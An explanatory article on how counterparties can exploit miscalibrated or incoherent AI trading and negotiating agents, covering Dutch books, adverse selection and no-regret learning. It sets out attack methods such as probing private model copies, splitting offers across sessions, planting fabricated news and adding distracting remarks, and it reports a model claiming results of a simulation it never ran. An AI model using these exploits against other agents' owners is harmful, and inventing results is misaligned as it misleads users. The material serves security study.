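# Miscalibrated AI agents as targets for exploitation in markets and negotiations

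## What is calibration, and how does its absence cost an agent money?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. It may place orders on an exchange, bid in an auction or haggle over a secondhand laptop. Each of these tasks requires it to estimate what things are worth and how likely events are, and some of its estimates will be wrong. If the counterparty (whoever is on the other side of the deal) can predict how they will be wrong, it can make money from the errors. Calibration is the match between the probabilities an agent states and how often the events then happen. Measuring it is the standard test for one such predictable error, so calibration matters for security as well as for good forecasting.

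Agents of this kind already handle real money. The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May. An agent can trade only with the funds in a dedicated account, but it may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and under the terms, the customer bears all the risk. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported in September that the company was offering ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. By Robinhood's count, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, and agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day.

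The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets users connect agents too (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts*, 2026). Charles Schwab, another large brokerage, has been more cautious and blocks agents that try to log in to client accounts (Cohen, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, 2026). It is also running a limited trial in which traders may connect one AI model to Schwab's systems, but the model cannot move client funds (EconoTimes, *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, 2026).

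### A probability as a price

Take a contract that pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. Prediction markets trade contracts of this form. If the event has probability p, the contract is worth, on average,

p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0 = $p.

A 70% chance is therefore worth 70 cents. An agent that puts the probability at 0.70 should buy the contract below 70 cents and sell it above that price, at least when the stakes are small enough for it to ignore risk. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) rely on this equivalence in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They ask language models for probabilities, treat the answers as prices, and calculate how much someone betting at those prices could make.

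When an agent is asked how likely an event is, its answer may or may not reflect a belief inside the model. Andrews and Sarkar say they measure responses, so the neutral term is "stated probability". A counterparty has little reason to care about the inner belief, but it does care whether the agent's orders follow the stated number. An agent that says 0.90 and then refuses to pay 60 cents is hard to exploit through that stated probability.

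A party's reservation price is the highest price it will pay as a buyer or the lowest it will accept as a seller. This price often depends on a probability. Suppose a secondhand laptop is worth $500 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it does not. An agent that gives it a 90% chance of working has a reservation price of $450. If only 70% of such laptops work, the reservation price should be $350, and a seller who has noticed the mistake could charge up to $100 more than that.

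### Calibration, coherence and accuracy

An agent is calibrated if the events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, about 60 of 100 events it puts at 0.60 should occur. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) states the condition more generally, requiring that the stated probabilities over a given set of events add up to the number of events that occur.

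Whether an agent looks calibrated depends on which set of forecasts is checked. Suppose an agent says 0.90 for 100 events, of which 70 happen, and 0.10 for another 100, of which 30 happen. Its probabilities add up to 100 and 100 events happen, so it is calibrated on average over all 200. But it is off by 20 percentage points within each group, and a counterparty can trade on one group at a time. Calibration measures therefore usually group forecasts by stated probability. *Expected calibration error*, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) applies to forecasts of prediction-market questions, is the average gap across groups between the stated probability and the fraction of events that happened, weighted by group size. This agent's error is 0.20.

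An agent is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than the results justify, or when it expects to succeed more often than it does. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model stated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, 0.617 on average, and then resolved 9 of them. If someone had bought a contract on each conjecture that paid $1 if the model resolved it, at a price equal to the model's stated probability, they would have paid $53.67 and collected $9. The middle and upper bands of the model's probabilities still carried useful information about which conjectures were more promising, so an agent can rank cases tolerably well and misprice nearly all of them.

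Conversely, a forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.30 every day is calibrated but, as Grünwald and Halpern (2014) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, not very informative. The forecast only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. This forecaster lacks refinement, also called sharpness. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) compares two calibrated weathermen, an uninformative one who always says 0.5 and a useful one who says only 0 or 1 and is always right.

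Accuracy depends on both calibration and refinement. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. For events that happen 70% of the time, always saying 0.70 scores 0.21 and always saying 0.90 scores 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 calibration error. The other 0.21 comes from not knowing which events will happen, and only better information can reduce it.

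An agent's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, for example, and a stock cannot be more likely to rise by 5% than to rise at all. Coherence is convenient to study because anyone can check it before the outcome is known, but it does not guarantee good forecasts. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but will be wrong.

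### Several ways to lose 15 cents

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to events that happen 70% of the time. A counterparty offers it a contract for 85 cents that pays $1 if one of these events happens. The agent expects to gain 5 cents by buying, but the contract is worth 70 cents, so it loses 15 cents on average. Over 100 such purchases, it pays $85, expects to get back $90 and gets back about $70.

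The agent makes 15 cents on seven in ten of these bets and loses its whole 85-cent stake on the other three. An owner who counts wins instead of dollars will think the agent is doing well.

The counterparty only has to know that events this agent rates at 0.90 happen 70% of the time, and needs no special knowledge of any particular event. Any price between 70 and 90 cents would have worked, and a seller asking just under 90 would have gained nearly 20 cents on average. The reverse error also loses money. An agent that says 0.10 for events that happen 30% of the time will sell the contract at 15 cents and lose 15 cents on average. An agent that said 0.70 would have turned down the original offer, so the full 15 cents counts as exploitation, the predictable gain that a counterparty makes from an agent's errors beyond what it would get from an agent without them.

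Höltgen argues that if two predictors are equally good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. He is responding to Perdomo and Recht (2025), whom he quotes as holding that calibration does little beyond helping people agree on what a forecast means. The example supports Höltgen, because the agent that forecasts 0.70 keeps its money even though it knows no more about the events than the agent that forecasts 0.90.

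Incoherence costs an agent money more reliably than miscalibration does. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to an event and 0.25 to its opposite. A counterparty sells it a $1 contract on each outcome at those prices and collects $1.15. Exactly one contract pays out, so the counterparty keeps 15 cents whatever happens. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, and assembling one requires no knowledge of the event. An agent that is miscalibrated but assigns 0.10 to the opposite event is safe from a Dutch book. It loses money only on average and may come out ahead on a given day.

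A perfectly calibrated agent can lose the same 15 cents if its counterparty is better informed. In this example, the agent gives each event a probability of 0.70, and 70% of the events happen. Half of the events have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance, but only the counterparty can tell which are which. The counterparty offers the contract at 65 cents only when the chance is 50%, so the agent expects to gain 5 cents but loses 15 on average. Economists call this adverse selection.

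This example is consistent with the well-known claim, repeated by Grünwald and Halpern, that whoever bets on a calibrated forecaster's probabilities will not lose money in the long run. They add the condition that the other side accepts all the bets, which the seller here does not do. The agent is calibrated across all the events, but when it trades, it gives a probability of 0.70 to events that happen half the time.

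An agent whose own estimates are sound can still lose money through weak strategy or gullibility. An agent with a weak strategy may know exactly what the laptop is worth and still open by offering its full reservation price of $350 to a seller who would have taken $250. A gullible agent may start from a sound estimate of 0.70, read a fabricated news item, move to 0.90 and buy at 85 cents. Its new estimate is as bad as the miscalibrated agent's, but the person who planted the story caused the error.

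The losses alone don't show which of these causes is responsible, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Lowering the estimate from 0.90 to 0.70 corrects the miscalibrated agent, but it can't help the agent facing a better-informed seller, because that agent already estimates 0.70.

### From forecasting error to security problem

Nobody is trying to exploit most forecasting errors. When a forecaster overstates the chance of rain, people carry umbrellas they don't need, but almost no one profits. Grünwald and Halpern analyse decisions under uncertainty as a game against a bookie, and they concede that in most practical situations no bookie is trying to make the decision-maker suffer. In a market or a negotiation, however, an agent may well face such an opponent.

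The bookie's main advantage is that it chooses which deals to offer. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.90 on ten equally common types of question. On nine types, the events happen 90% of the time, but on the tenth, whether a small company's drug will win approval, they happen only 70% of the time. Across all ten types, 88% of the events happen, so the expected calibration error is only 0.02. If the bookie sells the agent only drug-approval contracts, at 85 cents for a $1 payout, it makes an average of 15 cents on each, the same as if the agent were equally overconfident on all ten types. A low average error on a tester's questions is therefore weak evidence that the agent will avoid losses when an opponent chooses the questions.

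A counterparty can also probe for a buyer's reservation price. On a $1 contract, it can offer 50 cents, then 75 or 25 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven offers locate the price to within a cent if the agent answers consistently. To tell whether that price is a mistake, the counterparty also needs a record of how similar events turned out. A random sample of 500 forecasts is usually enough to detect a large error. Höltgen proves that if the average calibration error over a whole population of forecasts is 0.20, it will appear smaller than 0.05 in under 0.4% of such samples. The agent's owner could run the same check. An outsider with access to the same model could do much of this testing in private, without risking money in the market.

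Copies of a model may share blind spots, so what the counterparty learns about one agent may apply to many. A human trader's blind spot is worth studying only if that one trader has enough money to lose. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, a Robinhood customer set up an agent by choosing among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, warn that trading agents read the same news feeds under near-identical policies, so a single fabricated post can push many of them into the same trade at once. Losses from a shared calibration error can also add up. If 10,000 agents each buy 100 of the overpriced contracts and lose 15 cents per contract, they lose $150,000 in total. But customers give their agents different instructions, data and spending limits, so some copies will pass up a deal that others take, and the counterparty's return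 on its research depends on how many of them behave alike.

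## When can a counterparty profit whatever happens?

When an agent's probabilities contradict one another, a counterparty can put together a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

### The theorem and its converse

If an agent will both buy and sell $1 contracts at its stated probabilities, and those probabilities break the laws of probability, a counterparty can always find a combination of bets that is certain to lose the agent money. This is the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out law by law. The laws are that no probability is below 0, that a certain event has probability 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other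 happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

When exactly one of two events will happen, a counterparty can profit from either outcome unless the agent's probabilities for the events add up to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which the agent gives event A a probability of 0.60 and event B a probability of 0.50. The counterparty sells the agent a contract on each event for a total of $1.10, then pays out $1 on whichever one happens. If the agent had said 0.60 and 0.30, the counterparty would have bought both contracts for 90 cents and collected $1.

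Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the laws of probability. Suppose the agent prices bets on the two possible outcomes at 0.60 and 0.40. Using those prices as probabilities, every bet has an average profit of zero, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money for the counterparty in both outcomes would have a positive average profit, so no such combination exists. The agent is protected only from certain losses and can still lose money on average.

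### How large is the guaranteed profit?

A counterparty can multiply any guaranteed profit by placing larger bets, so a useful measure has to fix the total stake. Andrews and Sarkar do this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a sum within given limits. The counterparty chooses a stake bᵢ on each event i, positive if it buys contracts from the agent and negative if it sells them. The price is the agent's stated probability, pᵢ. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The program then finds the stakes that maximise

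min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the counterparty's profit in outcome j, and the minimum is its profit in the worst outcome. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, the best choice is to sell half a contract on each event. The counterparty collects 55 cents, pays out 50 and keeps 5 cents per $1 staked. (The stake here is the face value of the contracts, not the cash that changes hands.)

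Those 5 cents also measure how far the agent's probabilities are from coherence. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so each probability would have to move by 0.05. More generally, for any set of events, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance is the largest change to any single probability.

If a coherent set of probabilities q is correct, the counterparty's average profit is Σᵢ bᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ). Because the stakes total at most 1, this cannot exceed the largest gap between any qᵢ and the corresponding pᵢ. A guaranteed profit cannot exceed the average profit, so it is also at most the largest gap. This holds for every coherent q, including the one nearest to p, which gives the tightest limit. The other half of the proof shows that the counterparty can reach that limit. It follows from the minimax theorem,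 a basic result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Here, the counterparty picks the stakes and an imaginary opponent picks the coherent probabilities, and the theorem implies that the order in which they choose makes no difference.

Andrews and Sarkar work through a real case, chosen because it was particularly incoherent. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall the next day by no more than one standard deviation (a measure of its typical daily movement) and 0.3833 that it would rise by less than one. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The counterparty buys a $1 contract on each separate range for a total of 78.33 cents and sells one on the combined range for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in either range, the counterparty collects $1 and pays out $1. If it lands elsewhere, no contract pays. The counterparty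 keeps 3.34 cents either way, which is 1.11 cents for each of the three contracts, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

The calculation is easy in the study because the next day's return has only four possible outcomes. But 30 unrelated yes-or-no claims have over a billion possible combinations of answers. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. This favours the counterparty, because an agent with many opinions cannot expect to find all its contradictions, while the counterparty needs only one and can search pairs and triples of related claims with little computation.

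### What Andrews and Sarkar found

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 language models on 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) between August and December 2025. They showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without its name, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain ones. Each question went to a fresh session, as if it came from a different user. With all the variants, they collected 365,100 answers.

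The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 against GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, to 0.1994 against Mistral Small 3.2, a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, which is a roughly hundredfold difference. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than GPT-OSS-120B, were no more coherent. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but someone choosing a trading agent on accuracy alone could easily miss a very large difference in coherence.

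Rounding can't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's small average profit, since rounding to four decimal places produces a profit of at most 0.00005. The model's errors are also repeatable. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical across all five runs, so a contradiction that a counterparty finds today will probably still be there tomorrow.

The researchers also tested several variations with GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions that linked two stocks, or two days, raised the guaranteed profit. Adding questions can never lower the guaranteed profit, so they also compared question sets of equal size. Some sets contained all the pieces of one event, whose probabilities must add up to that event's probability, while others took pieces from different events. The sets with all the pieces of one event gave a higher profit, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for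 two days.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence by an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning, had 70% phone battery, or felt really optimistic about the stock. Most of the seven notes made the model significantly less coherent. A counterparty that negotiates by message can write such remarks, but nobody has shown that it could steer the resulting errors in a chosen direction.

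A table of past frequencies reduced incoherence, but a news headline about the company and instructions for calculating the forecast each increased it. Asking about all 14 events in a single query nearly eliminated it, so the model could evidently give coherent answers when the related questions appeared together.

Andrews and Sarkar stress that the forecasts in this study were not tradable and that their "profits" measure incoherence, not financial returns. If an agent added a trading margin, buying at 1 cent below its stated probability and selling at 1 cent above, the guaranteed profit per $1 staked would fall by exactly 1 cent. That margin exceeds the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B on 94 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents on a $1 contract, and few people would want to trade with an agent that charged so much. In general, an agent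 with separate buying and selling prices is safe from a sure loss exactly when some coherent set of probabilities fits between them, a rule that the statistician Peter Walley published in 1991 and Dragonevskiy restates.

### The same question in two wordings

A counterparty can also make a sure profit if the agent prices the same contract differently when it is worded differently. Filbry and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whether direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, and in a separate chat asked whether the death toll would reach four figures. These are the same event, but the model gave a probability of 3% the first time and 10% the second. At those prices, a counterparty could buy a contract from the agent for 3 cents, sell it back for 10 and keep 7 cents, however the conflict went. In economics, the "law of one price" is the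 principle that identical goods should cost the same, and Dragonevskiy calls a bet that exploits its failure a law-of-one-price book.

Dragonevskiy argues that the usual way of training language models on text creates this problem. Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of the training text, and one always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. Each has a characteristic style but sometimes writes in the other's. They use their own style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ measures how closely style tracks authorship. A model that has learned to predict the text perfectly will then give the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second's. With ρ = 0.4, the answers are 70% and 30%. The counterparty asks in the second style and buys at 30 cents, then asks in the first style and sells at 70 cents, keeping 40 cents. In general, the profit is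 ρ dollars on a pair of $1 contracts, or ρ/2 per unit staked. More text or a larger model doesn't close the gap, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about who wrote a passage in the training text, so a model that responds to style there could be called rational. But someone questioning a deployed model chooses the wording freely, and that choice is no evidence about whether the claim is true. If the asker is also the counterparty, it is in effect choosing the price. The theorem applies to a model trained only to predict text. Developers train their assistants further, and the theorem does not show how much of the gap remains afterwards.

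Dragonevskiy's first experiment tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained to follow instructions, on 600 sets of related claims. Some claims were about fictional things and others about real ones, such as capitals and the heights of mountains. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to stop if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 for every model, because incoherence would then be too small to justify the project. The medians were between 0 and 0.024, which met the condition for stopping.

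A second analysis of the same data found larger profits. When Dragonevskiy compared answers to a yes-or-no question in Russian with answers to a true-or-false question in English, the counterparty's average profit per unit staked was 0.15 against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.02 against a 3-billion model from the same family and 0.06 against the 7-billion one. The 7-billion model was almost perfectly consistent about capitals, but it seemed not to know the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers. For those topics, the median profit against it was above 0.4 on books that combined rewordings and negations.

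These figures deserve some caution because Dragonevskiy found them after the planned test had come out negative, and the models are tiny by current standards. The low medians also don't show that the models' probabilities are accurate. The 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1, and a model that is certain of everything can be coherent but badly wrong. Dragonevskiy then trained models against an artificial trader that searches for these bets.

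Filbry and colleagues used larger models and questions about real future events. They checked three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that contains it, and rewording must not change the answer. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Buying the first contract and selling the second brings in 20 cents, plus $1 if the figure is between 70% and 75%. When all the questions shared one chat, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4, a newer Google model, failed in one of 30 scenarios.

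Filbry and colleagues counted every violation, however small, so their percentages are a poor guide to how much money is at stake. They agree with Andrews and Sarkar that contradictions arise mainly when a model answers each question without access to its earlier answers. Longer reasoning about a single question may not prevent them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations in 2025 even in models that used extended reasoning.

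### Could a counterparty actually place these bets?

Philosophers have used the Dutch book theorem mainly to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational. The claim that matters for security is that a counterparty can take an incoherent agent's money. Several well-known objections weaken one of these claims much more than the other.

Critics often object that real people don't meet bookies who know their degrees of belief and can make them bet. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that being open to a Dutch book is "not a real practical liability" but argues that beliefs that leave someone open to one are still irrational. Someone who believes a claim to degree 2/3 should, other things being equal, regard 2-to-1 odds on it as fair. If a person's beliefs justify each of several bets that together must lose, something is wrong with the beliefs, even if the person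 never gambles. This defense is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs alone do not make a bet fair, because what someone wants matters too.

The objection that there is no bookmaker is much weaker for AI agents, since a counterparty can question a copy of the same model in private. Catonini and Lanzani's *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* adds that a bookmaker can find a profitable set of bets by trial and error without knowing the agent's beliefs, and that an investor may assemble a losing set from the assets on sale without any bookmaker. However, the copy will lack the agent's private instructions and data, so its answers are only a guide to the agent's prices.

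An agent can also refuse to bet, which limits the security claim. The theorem assumes that the counterparty picks the size and direction of every bet. An agent that constantly posts buy and sell prices comes close to meeting this assumption. An agent that invests a customer's savings does not, because it can wait for trades it likes and may turn down an offer simply because someone is keen to make it. It can also check whether a new trade, combined with its existing ones, would lock in a loss. To do this it must keep and consult a record of its positions, so an agent that starts each session from nothing cannot make the check.

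The theorem also assumes that an agent willing to take each bet separately will take them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. They might risk $2 on either of two bets but would not take both, since they could lose their bus fare. This is a serious problem for the claim about rationality, because the argument depends on adding up the values of separate bets. It matters less for the security claim when the stakes are small compared with the agent's funds. But an agent that evaluates all the bets together may notice that it cannot win overall. The experiments with grouped questions suggest that current models would often notice this, so a counterparty has good reason to spread its offers across sessions.

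Other objections do not weaken the security claim. The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that incoherent prices that expose an agent to a sure loss also give it a sure gain if every bet is reversed, which he calls a "Czech book". This complicates the case for calling incoherence irrational, but a counterparty that wants to make money will not choose the losing side. Similarly, an agent may reasonably give a probability of 0.5 to a mathematical statement it has no idea how to prove, but someone who has proved it can buy a contract on it for 50 cents and be certain of collecting $1.

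An agent also has a reason to make its probabilities coherent even if it never bets. Dragonevskiy, extending a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, proves that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the sum of squared changes, improves the Brier score in every possible outcome. For example, changing the probabilities of A and B from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the score from 0.205 to 0.2025 if A happens and from 0.305 to 0.3025 if B does.

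### Profiting from how an agent learns

An agent whose probabilities are coherent at every moment can still lose for certain if it revises them in the wrong way. Under the standard rule for learning, an agent that learns a new fact adopts the probabilities it had already assigned conditional on that fact. The philosopher David Lewis worked out how to exploit an agent that plans to break this rule.

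Christensen illustrates the method with a dinner. A diner thinks there is a 50% chance that his department's chair has booked a restaurant called Thong Thai, and a 90% chance that he will enjoy the meal if so. But if he learned that they were going there, he would lower the 90% to 80%. A bookie who knows all this offers him two bets now and, if the booking is at Thong Thai, a third later. The diner regards each bet as fair when he accepts it.

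| | Thong Thai, enjoys it | Thong Thai, doesn't enjoy it | Another restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, now | +$10 | −$90 | $0 |
| Bet 2, now | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3, after he learns it is Thong Thai | −$20 | +$80 | no bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookie has to know in advance how the diner will react to the news. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that someone with no fixed rule for changing their mind can't be forced into a guaranteed loss this way. Few people have such a rule, and fewer would reveal it. A language model is easier to predict, because a counterparty can show the news to a copy of the model beforehand and record its answer.

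Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models learn from evidence, though they constructed no bets over time. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from a series of experiments, given all the relevant probabilities. Models that answered without reasoning first strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments, while recent models that reasoned first were almost exactly right. A harder version required simulation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, it reported the results of a simulation it had never performed. In one case, it gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With code, it answered 27%. An agent's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation may therefore depend on how much reasoning its owner pays for and which tools it has.

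An agent can face a sure loss over time without being irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Christensen's examples, in which a man has taken a drug that will convince him within an hour that he can fly. He is right to disbelieve it now. But if the drug is certain to work, a counterparty can buy a contract from him for 1 cent now that pays out if he can fly, and sell it back to him for 99 cents in an hour. An agent about to read a convincing forgery is in much the same position.

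Catonini and Lanzani prove that an agent is safe from a guaranteed loss over time if and only if its beliefs follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The agent is safe even if it is wrong about how likely each piece of evidence was, provided it does not believe in something the evidence has ruled out. But it can still lose on average whatever the true state of the world, unless it is also right about how likely each piece of evidence was.

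The main example is a man named Larry who wants to watch fireworks. They may be at the square, the marina or the park, and he takes the first bus that comes, which is equally likely to go to any of the three. If he ends up in the wrong place, he thinks there is a 75% chance that the bus before his went to the right one. In fact, the fireworks are equally likely to be at either of the two remaining places. A bookmaker offers him a bet that pays $9 if the earlier bus went to the right place and costs him $10 if it didn't. Larry expects to gain $4.25. But wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to win or lose, so he loses 50 cents on average each time he takes the bet.

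The bookmaker's own estimates don't have to be perfect. Because Larry is 75% confident, he would risk almost $3 to win $1. At those stakes, Catonini and Lanzani's result implies that the bookmaker still profits if it has misjudged the relative chances of Larry arriving at each place by any factor up to nearly three.

Larry may well win on a single night, and the bookmaker's profit is reliable only over many nights or many Larrys. Catonini and Lanzani note that a large population facing different situations would bear the full average loss, and thousands of copies of one model reading different news would be such a population. In their financial example, startups hit or miss a series of milestones. One success makes the next more likely, but the startups treat each milestone as independent evidence of their quality. If half of all startups are good, one that hits its first four milestones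 should put its chance of being good at 87%, but puts it at 94%. An investor offers these startups slightly cheap loans in exchange for half the company if the startup turns out to be bad. It also offers to buy startups that had two successes and two failures, in a particular order, for a little less than they are worth. The startups accept both deals. On average, good startups lose because some of them sell too cheaply, and bad ones lose because some of them took the loan.

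## Does calibration protect an agent from an opponent who adapts?

Calibration protects an agent from an adaptive opponent up to a limit that depends on the game. An agent that meets the same opponent many times usually learns from the opponent's past behavior. An opponent that understands how the agent learns can mislead it for a while and then profit from its response. But if the agent's forecasts of the opponent's moves are calibrated, and the agent acts optimally on them, this kind of manipulation gains the opponent nothing in the long run. The argument depends on a quantity called swap regret.

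### External regret and swap regret

Regret measures how much more an agent would have earned if it had chosen differently, given what actually happened. Suppose an agent buys from one of three suppliers each day. The table lists the agent's choices and the profit available from each supplier.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | $3 | $3 | $0 | $0 | $6 |
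| Supplier B | $0 | $0 | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Supplier C | $0 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Agent | A, $3 | A, $3 | B, $2 | B, $2 | $10 |

External regret is how much more the agent would have earned by using the best single action throughout. Using supplier C every day would also have earned $10, so the agent's external regret is zero. Swap regret is how much more the agent would have earned if, for each action it used, it had replaced every use with whichever action would have earned the most on those days. Here the best replacement keeps A and replaces B with C, which adds $3 on each of the last two days, so the swap regret is $6. Swap regret is never lower than external regret, because replacing every action with the same one is a permitted swap.

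A learning algorithm has "no regret" of either kind if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the payoffs. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several simple algorithms with no external regret. One of them, exponential weights, picks each action with a probability that grows with the action's past payoffs.

### Why calibrated forecasts leave no swap regret

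Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1997 that forecasts are calibrated exactly when acting optimally on them leaves no swap regret in any decision. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, illustrate this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. A calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the rest. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time. On either set of days, switching to the other action would make them wrong 80% of the time.

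The same reasoning applies to any decision. The best action for a 70% chance is also the best action, in hindsight, for a batch of events of which 70% happened. If a forecaster says 0.90 for events that happen 70% of the time, some decisions will call for one action at 0.90 and another at 0.70, such as whether to buy the $1 contract at 85 cents in the earlier example. Replacing every "buy" with "decline" would have saved the agent an average of 15 cents per contract, which is its swap regret. At a price of 60 or 95 cents, the same forecast would have caused no regret, because the agent would have made the right choice anyway.

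*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines Calibration Decision Loss as the largest swap regret per round that a set of forecasts could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. Regret grows with the stakes, so the measure needs this limit, which in effect means that no more than $1 can depend on the choice. For the agent that says 0.90 instead of 0.70, the worst decision is whether to spend $1 on contracts priced just under 90 cents. The dollar buys about 1.11 contracts, each worth 20 cents less than its price, so the agent loses about 22 cents. Its Calibration Decision Loss is 0.22, and its expected calibration error is 0.20.

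The two measures are not always so close. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster who says 0.4 when the true frequency is 0.2 and 0.6 when it is 0.8. The forecaster's expected calibration error is 0.20, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50% loses nothing, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. The same forecasts would lead to losses in other decisions, and Hu and Wu prove that the Calibration Decision Loss lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice the expected calibration error.

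Taking the worst decision makes sense for security because a counterparty that sets the price is choosing the decision. But the measure uses the same decision in every round. A counterparty that adjusts its price to each forecast could earn more. It could sell to this forecaster at 39 cents when the forecast is 0.4 and buy from it at 61 cents when the forecast is 0.6, making an average of 19 cents per trade.

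An agent's owner cannot measure Calibration Decision Loss reliably from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Because no probability repeats, each forecast should, in hindsight, have been 0 or 1. The loss measured on a sample of any size is therefore at least 1/9, even though the true loss is zero. The agent can fix this by rounding its forecasts before acting on them, so that many events share each rounded value. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a version of the measure for agents that round, and prove that its sampling error is close to the smallest possible.

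### How an opponent can exploit a learning agent

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an opponent can earn from an agent that learns while they play the same game repeatedly. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy, possibly a random mix of moves, to which the other side responds optimally. Under mild conditions, an opponent can earn almost this much per round from any agent with no external regret by playing the same mix every round while the agent learns the best response.

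Against some agents, it can earn much more. In the game below, adapted from their example, the opponent chooses a row and the agent chooses a column at the same time. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the agent's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | $0, $0.10 | −$2, −$1 | −$2, $0 |
| Bottom | $0, −$1 | −$2, $1 | $2, $0 |

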